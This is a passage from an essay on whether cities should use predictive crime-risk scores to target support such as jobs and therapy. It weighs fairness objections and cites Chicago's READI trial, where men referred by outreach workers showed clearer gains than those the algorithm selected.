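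Her proposal answers several objections to using an accurate score. A city that uses East's crime rate as a reason to fund jobs there is repairing the effects of injustice instead of compounding them, and it weakens the racial pattern that worries Eidelson. West's voters could also cite the crime rate in good faith if they were paying to reduce it. The complaint about individual treatment still applies, but now to people in West, where someone with the same problems might miss out on help because of his address.

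Support can still do harm. A letter telling a young man that a computer program has flagged him as a likely criminal is insulting even if it comes with a job offer, and the offer is hardly voluntary if a judge will later hold a refusal against him. Support may also come too late when a man is threatening to kill a former partner this week. The argument for restraining him rests on what he has said and done, and his postcode adds very little.

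A city also can't assume that support will work. Monica Bhatt, Sara Heller and colleagues tested READI, a Chicago programme that offered men at very high risk of gun violence 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy. They reported in 2024 that it produced no statistically significant change in their overall index of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but this could have been chance once they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. An algorithm chose some of the men and local outreach workers referred others, and the clearest reductions were among those the outreach workers referred. A score that accurately identifies the people most likely to be involved in violence may therefore not be the best way to find those a programme can help.
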